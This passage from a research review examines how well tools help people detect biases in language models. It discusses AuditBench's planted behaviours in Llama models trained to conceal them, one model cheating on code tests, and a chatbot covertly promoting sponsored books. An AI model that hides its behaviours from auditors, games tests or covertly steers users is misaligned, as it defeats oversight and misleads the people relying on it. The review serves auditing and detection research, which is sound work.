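A good detection tool helps people find biases that a model has, without leading them to report ones it doesn't have. Few studies of non-experts measure this directly. Most measure something easier, such as whether people like the tool.

People can find a tool easy to use and still misread it. BiasTestGPT got a good usability score, but one participant in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues misread its bias score, saying it "seems clear, the higher the value the more bias". A score of 50% means the model leans neither way, so a model that scores 10% is as biased as one that scores 90%, in the opposite direction. Participants also reported greater awareness, but this doesn't show that they could recognise a bias.

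Counting the problems people report measures their effort better than their accuracy, because a tool can raise the count by encouraging trivial or imaginary complaints. A knowledge test, like the one for PatchLens users, measures how well people understand language models, but someone could get full marks and still miss that a model writes warmer reference letters for men than for women.

To measure a tool's accuracy, researchers need to know whether the model has the bias. They can plant a bias in a model and count how many people find it with the tool, which gives the hit rate. They also need to give other people a model without the bias and count how many report it anyway, which gives the false alarm rate, because a tool that made everyone report the bias would have a perfect hit rate.

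The owner ultimately wants a better model. Deng and colleagues asked ten professionals whether the WeAudit reports were useful, but didn't track whether anyone fixed the problems reported. A study that tracked fixes would also have to repeat the original tests, because a fix can work in one format and fail in another, as happened with the dialect ratings.

| Study | Participants | Main measures |
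| --- | --- | --- |
| Kocielnik and colleagues (BiasTestGPT) | 8 | Ease of use, self-reported awareness |
| Deng and colleagues (WeAudit) | 45 | Number and content of reports |
| Guo and colleagues (Bias-a-Thon) | 52 | Biased answers that recurred |
| Lincroft and colleagues (PatchLens) | 61 | Knowledge, ease of use |
| Correll and colleagues | 83 | Trust in a biased model, agreement with it |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200, about half with machine learning experience | Willingness to recommend faulty and sound models |
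| Chen and colleagues (prompt coaching) | 344 | Self-reported awareness and trust |
| Goyal and colleagues | 350 | Perceived fairness, fairness of decisions |
| *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* | 769 | Whether people noticed a bias |

Two of these studies, the one by Adebayo and colleagues and *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, included an unbiased version for comparison, but neither tested a language model.

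### AuditBench

To test tools on language models with known biases, researchers have mostly given the tools to software agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally.

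The team planted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. Whichever tool it had, it could also write a system prompt and chat with the model, much as a person could. One right guess out of ten counted as success, as in the introspection adapter's test, which used the same models but separate runs. The table shows some of the original results.

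| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text that the model continued, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers after steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

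For the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and gave the agent all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone.

The tools' success rates varied widely between models. Continuing raw text worked in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. That makes sense, because the tool has the model write the kind of text it learned from. Tools that read or alter activations also helped with these models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training in concealment, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

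An owner's training examples usually look more like those conversations than like documents about a model's habits, so the most impressive results are the least relevant to an owner. But an accidental bias may be easier to find than these behaviours, because nobody trains a model to hide it.

One of the successes involved a bias in favour of users who were Anthropic researchers. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered it. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different AI companies and compared the feedback each received. It identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

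### When the investigator misses the clue

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal the right clue without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making a model continue raw text, it never used it.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them claim faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

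A good clue didn't always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the visible tests. A sparse autoencoder picked up features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

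AuditBench has no results for human users, who could fail in the same ways. The philosophy students who tried the logit lens, for instance, found it harder to design an experiment than to use the tool. A person who knows the subject might recognise a clue that the agent missed, but might also give up before reading 50 summaries. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but the team members were researchers. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a non-expert would do. Still, the large gain from ready-made prompts is a reason to build them into tools for non-experts.

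The scoring also doesn't count wrong guesses, and all 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often a tool raises a false alarm about a normal model. Some guesses that don't match the planted behaviour may still be right, because the researchers didn't remove the habits Llama already had.

### Are the planted behaviours really there?

If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an investigator may miss it through no fault of the tool. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened models with 13 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours before using them in their own experiments. They preregistered two criteria:

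- The model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it.
- The model had to show it much more often than the original model, Qwen3-14B. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to be above 20 percentage points.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 60 of 100 answers and the original model does so in 30. The difference is 30 points, but the confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43, so the model fails. If the original model flatters the user in only 25 answers, the interval runs from about 22 to 48, and the model passes.

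Only seven of the 13 models passed. The other six were meant to flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russia, hide messages in training data or write reward functions that a model could exploit. A model can have the intended behaviour and still fail. A subtle preference may appear in fewer than half of its answers, and if the original model already flatters people often, the gap between the two models can't be large.

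The screening also doesn't overturn the main AuditBench results. Kane and colleagues checked only the Qwen versions that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training in concealment. The main results come from Llama, where Sheshadri and colleagues found that every altered model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original did. Still, the screening shows that researchers should check the answer key for each model they use.

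Keeping only the clear cases can exclude subtle biases. AuditBench's own descriptions call the self-promotion and the loyalty to Russia "subtle", and both models failed. Without such models, a benchmark couldn't show whether a tool would detect slightly less enthusiastic job references for women.

Kane and colleagues tested a detection method on the seven remaining models. The method trains a small share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model learns the behaviour more readily than a comparison model, it may already have a hidden tendency towards it. The method distinguished all seven models from the original, but the researchers did not establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

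### Do planted behaviours resemble accidental ones?

Planting a behaviour can change a model in ways that make a tool look better or worse than it is. Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, which make some tools look better. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found an effect that makes tools look worse. They examined 80 small models that earlier researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason when asked to explain its decision.

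The team retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of their general ability. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most ability. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the training method strongly affects how easily such tools detect a planted quirk, even when the models show the quirk equally often.

To make test models more realistic, Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest blending the weights of the trained model with those of the base model:

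W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_trained

With q = 1, the model keeps the full planted behaviour and any damage from training. Lowering q makes the model more like the base model but weakens the behaviour, so researchers have to choose a value that reduces the damage without losing too much of the behaviour.

The researchers also planted three biases that a medical model might plausibly learn by accident. One model leans towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third towards low doses for Asian patients. To check that the patient's sex, age or race triggers the bias, they compared each case with a version that leaves out that detail. For a tool that looks for social bias, these models are a better test than the AuditBench model that defends the dignity of inanimate objects.

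Behaviours that nobody planted are a harder test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of them by looking for unexpected answers to real prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 answers. The mistake came from the names of two variables, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

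The team then had a language model predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. The predicting model always had the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use a tool that reads activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. This held for both models under study and all three models that made the predictions.

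Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to detect because they add something to the activations that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word. With the code, the cause was already in the prompt. A tool might show that the model was representing variable names and number ranges without showing that the names had led to the mistake about the ranges. Where changing the prompt did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

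Although the experiment tested predictions about known behaviours rather than searches for unknown biases, it gives some reason to expect these tools to do worse on accidental biases than on planted ones. A counterfactual test is more direct for behaviours like these.

### Measuring false alarms

Researchers can measure false alarms by removing every real pattern from the data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) does this for software that looks for kinds of question on which a model makes unusually many errors. The researchers kept the questions and the number of errors the same but shuffled which questions had the errors, so any pattern the software then found was a false alarm.

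Researchers tested the software on data they had shuffled 50,000 times. On one set of questions, it confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.4% of the shuffles with one setting and 3.7% with a stricter one. They also planted real patterns, which the software confirmed about 80% of the time only when the error rates differed by at least 36 percentage points. A tool that raises few false alarms may therefore miss many real patterns.

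Evaluators can also make a tool look better by deciding what counts as a correct detection after seeing its results. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a study that guarded against this by fixing the judging rules before any models were trained and sealing the list of planted flaws. A language model then audited each prediction model by querying it. In all three attempts, it noticed that one model had reversed the effect of age on the risk of death, but it missed a weaker flaw, the reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder. An ordinary audit program found both flaws, which is a good reason to compare any new tool with a simple one.

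### The experiment that would settle most

The most informative experiment would give lay people a language model with or without a planted bias, and either a detection tool or no tool. No published study appears to have done this, though two come close.

Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty and sound models, with and without explanations. They also checked which models relied on the shortcut. Adding it to an image had to change a faulty model's answer as expected more than 85% of the time, and a sound model's less than 10%. But they tested image classifiers, not language models, and the participants' ratings don't show how many people identified the shortcut.

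Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61.2% of people chose one, but only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. Those who noticed it identified the favoured books with an average accuracy of 80.1%. A detection tool might therefore help by alerting people to bias they would otherwise miss. The study didn't test such a tool, and every version of the service promoted the sponsored books in some way, so the results can't show how often people would wrongly report bias in an unbiased one.

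With the water company's chatbot, the full experiment could work like this:

1. Fine-tune two versions on the same letters, but teach one of them to refuse more extensions to people who write informally. Confirm the difference with a counterfactual test.
2. Recruit people without training in machine learning, and randomly assign each person to one version, with or without the tool. Everyone can chat with the model and has the same amount of time.
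3. Ask each person whether the chatbot has a bias and, if so, what it is. Judges who don't know which version the person had compare the answer with a description written in advance.
4. Compare the hit rates for the biased version and the false alarm rates for the other.

Participants may also find a real bias that nobody planted, so researchers should test any unexpected claim before counting it as a false alarm.

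Suppose 30% of people find the bias without the tool and 60% find it with the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 0.6 and 0.3, and p̄ is their average, 0.45. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is (1.379 + 0.563)² / 0.09, or about 42 people per group. With four groups, the experiment needs 168 people, fewer than several of the studies in the first table used.

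A less effective tool would need a much larger experiment. Detecting an increase in the hit rate from 30% to 40% takes about 356 people per group. Detecting an increase in the false alarm rate from 10% to 20% takes about 199 per group. An experiment with 168 people could therefore show that a tool doubled the hit rate, but would probably fail to detect that increase in false alarms.

The two rates have to be considered together, and a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime") does this:

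d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. If a tool raises the hit rate from 30% to 60% but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 40%, d′ falls from 0.76 to 0.51. The tool has made people more suspicious but worse at telling a biased model from an unbiased one.

*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) shows that this kind of scoring works with untrained people. Participants looked for biased words in news text, and the researchers compared their choices with those of experts. One visual aid, Bias Highlights, raised the share of biased words that participants found from 25% to 37%. The share of their choices that were correct also rose from 77% to 82%, so the aid didn't just make them mark more words.

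A good result for one planted bias might not hold for others. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a bias unrelated to social groups and with one that is barely large enough to matter. They would need new participants for each bias, because people who have just found one, or been told the answer, know there may be something to find.
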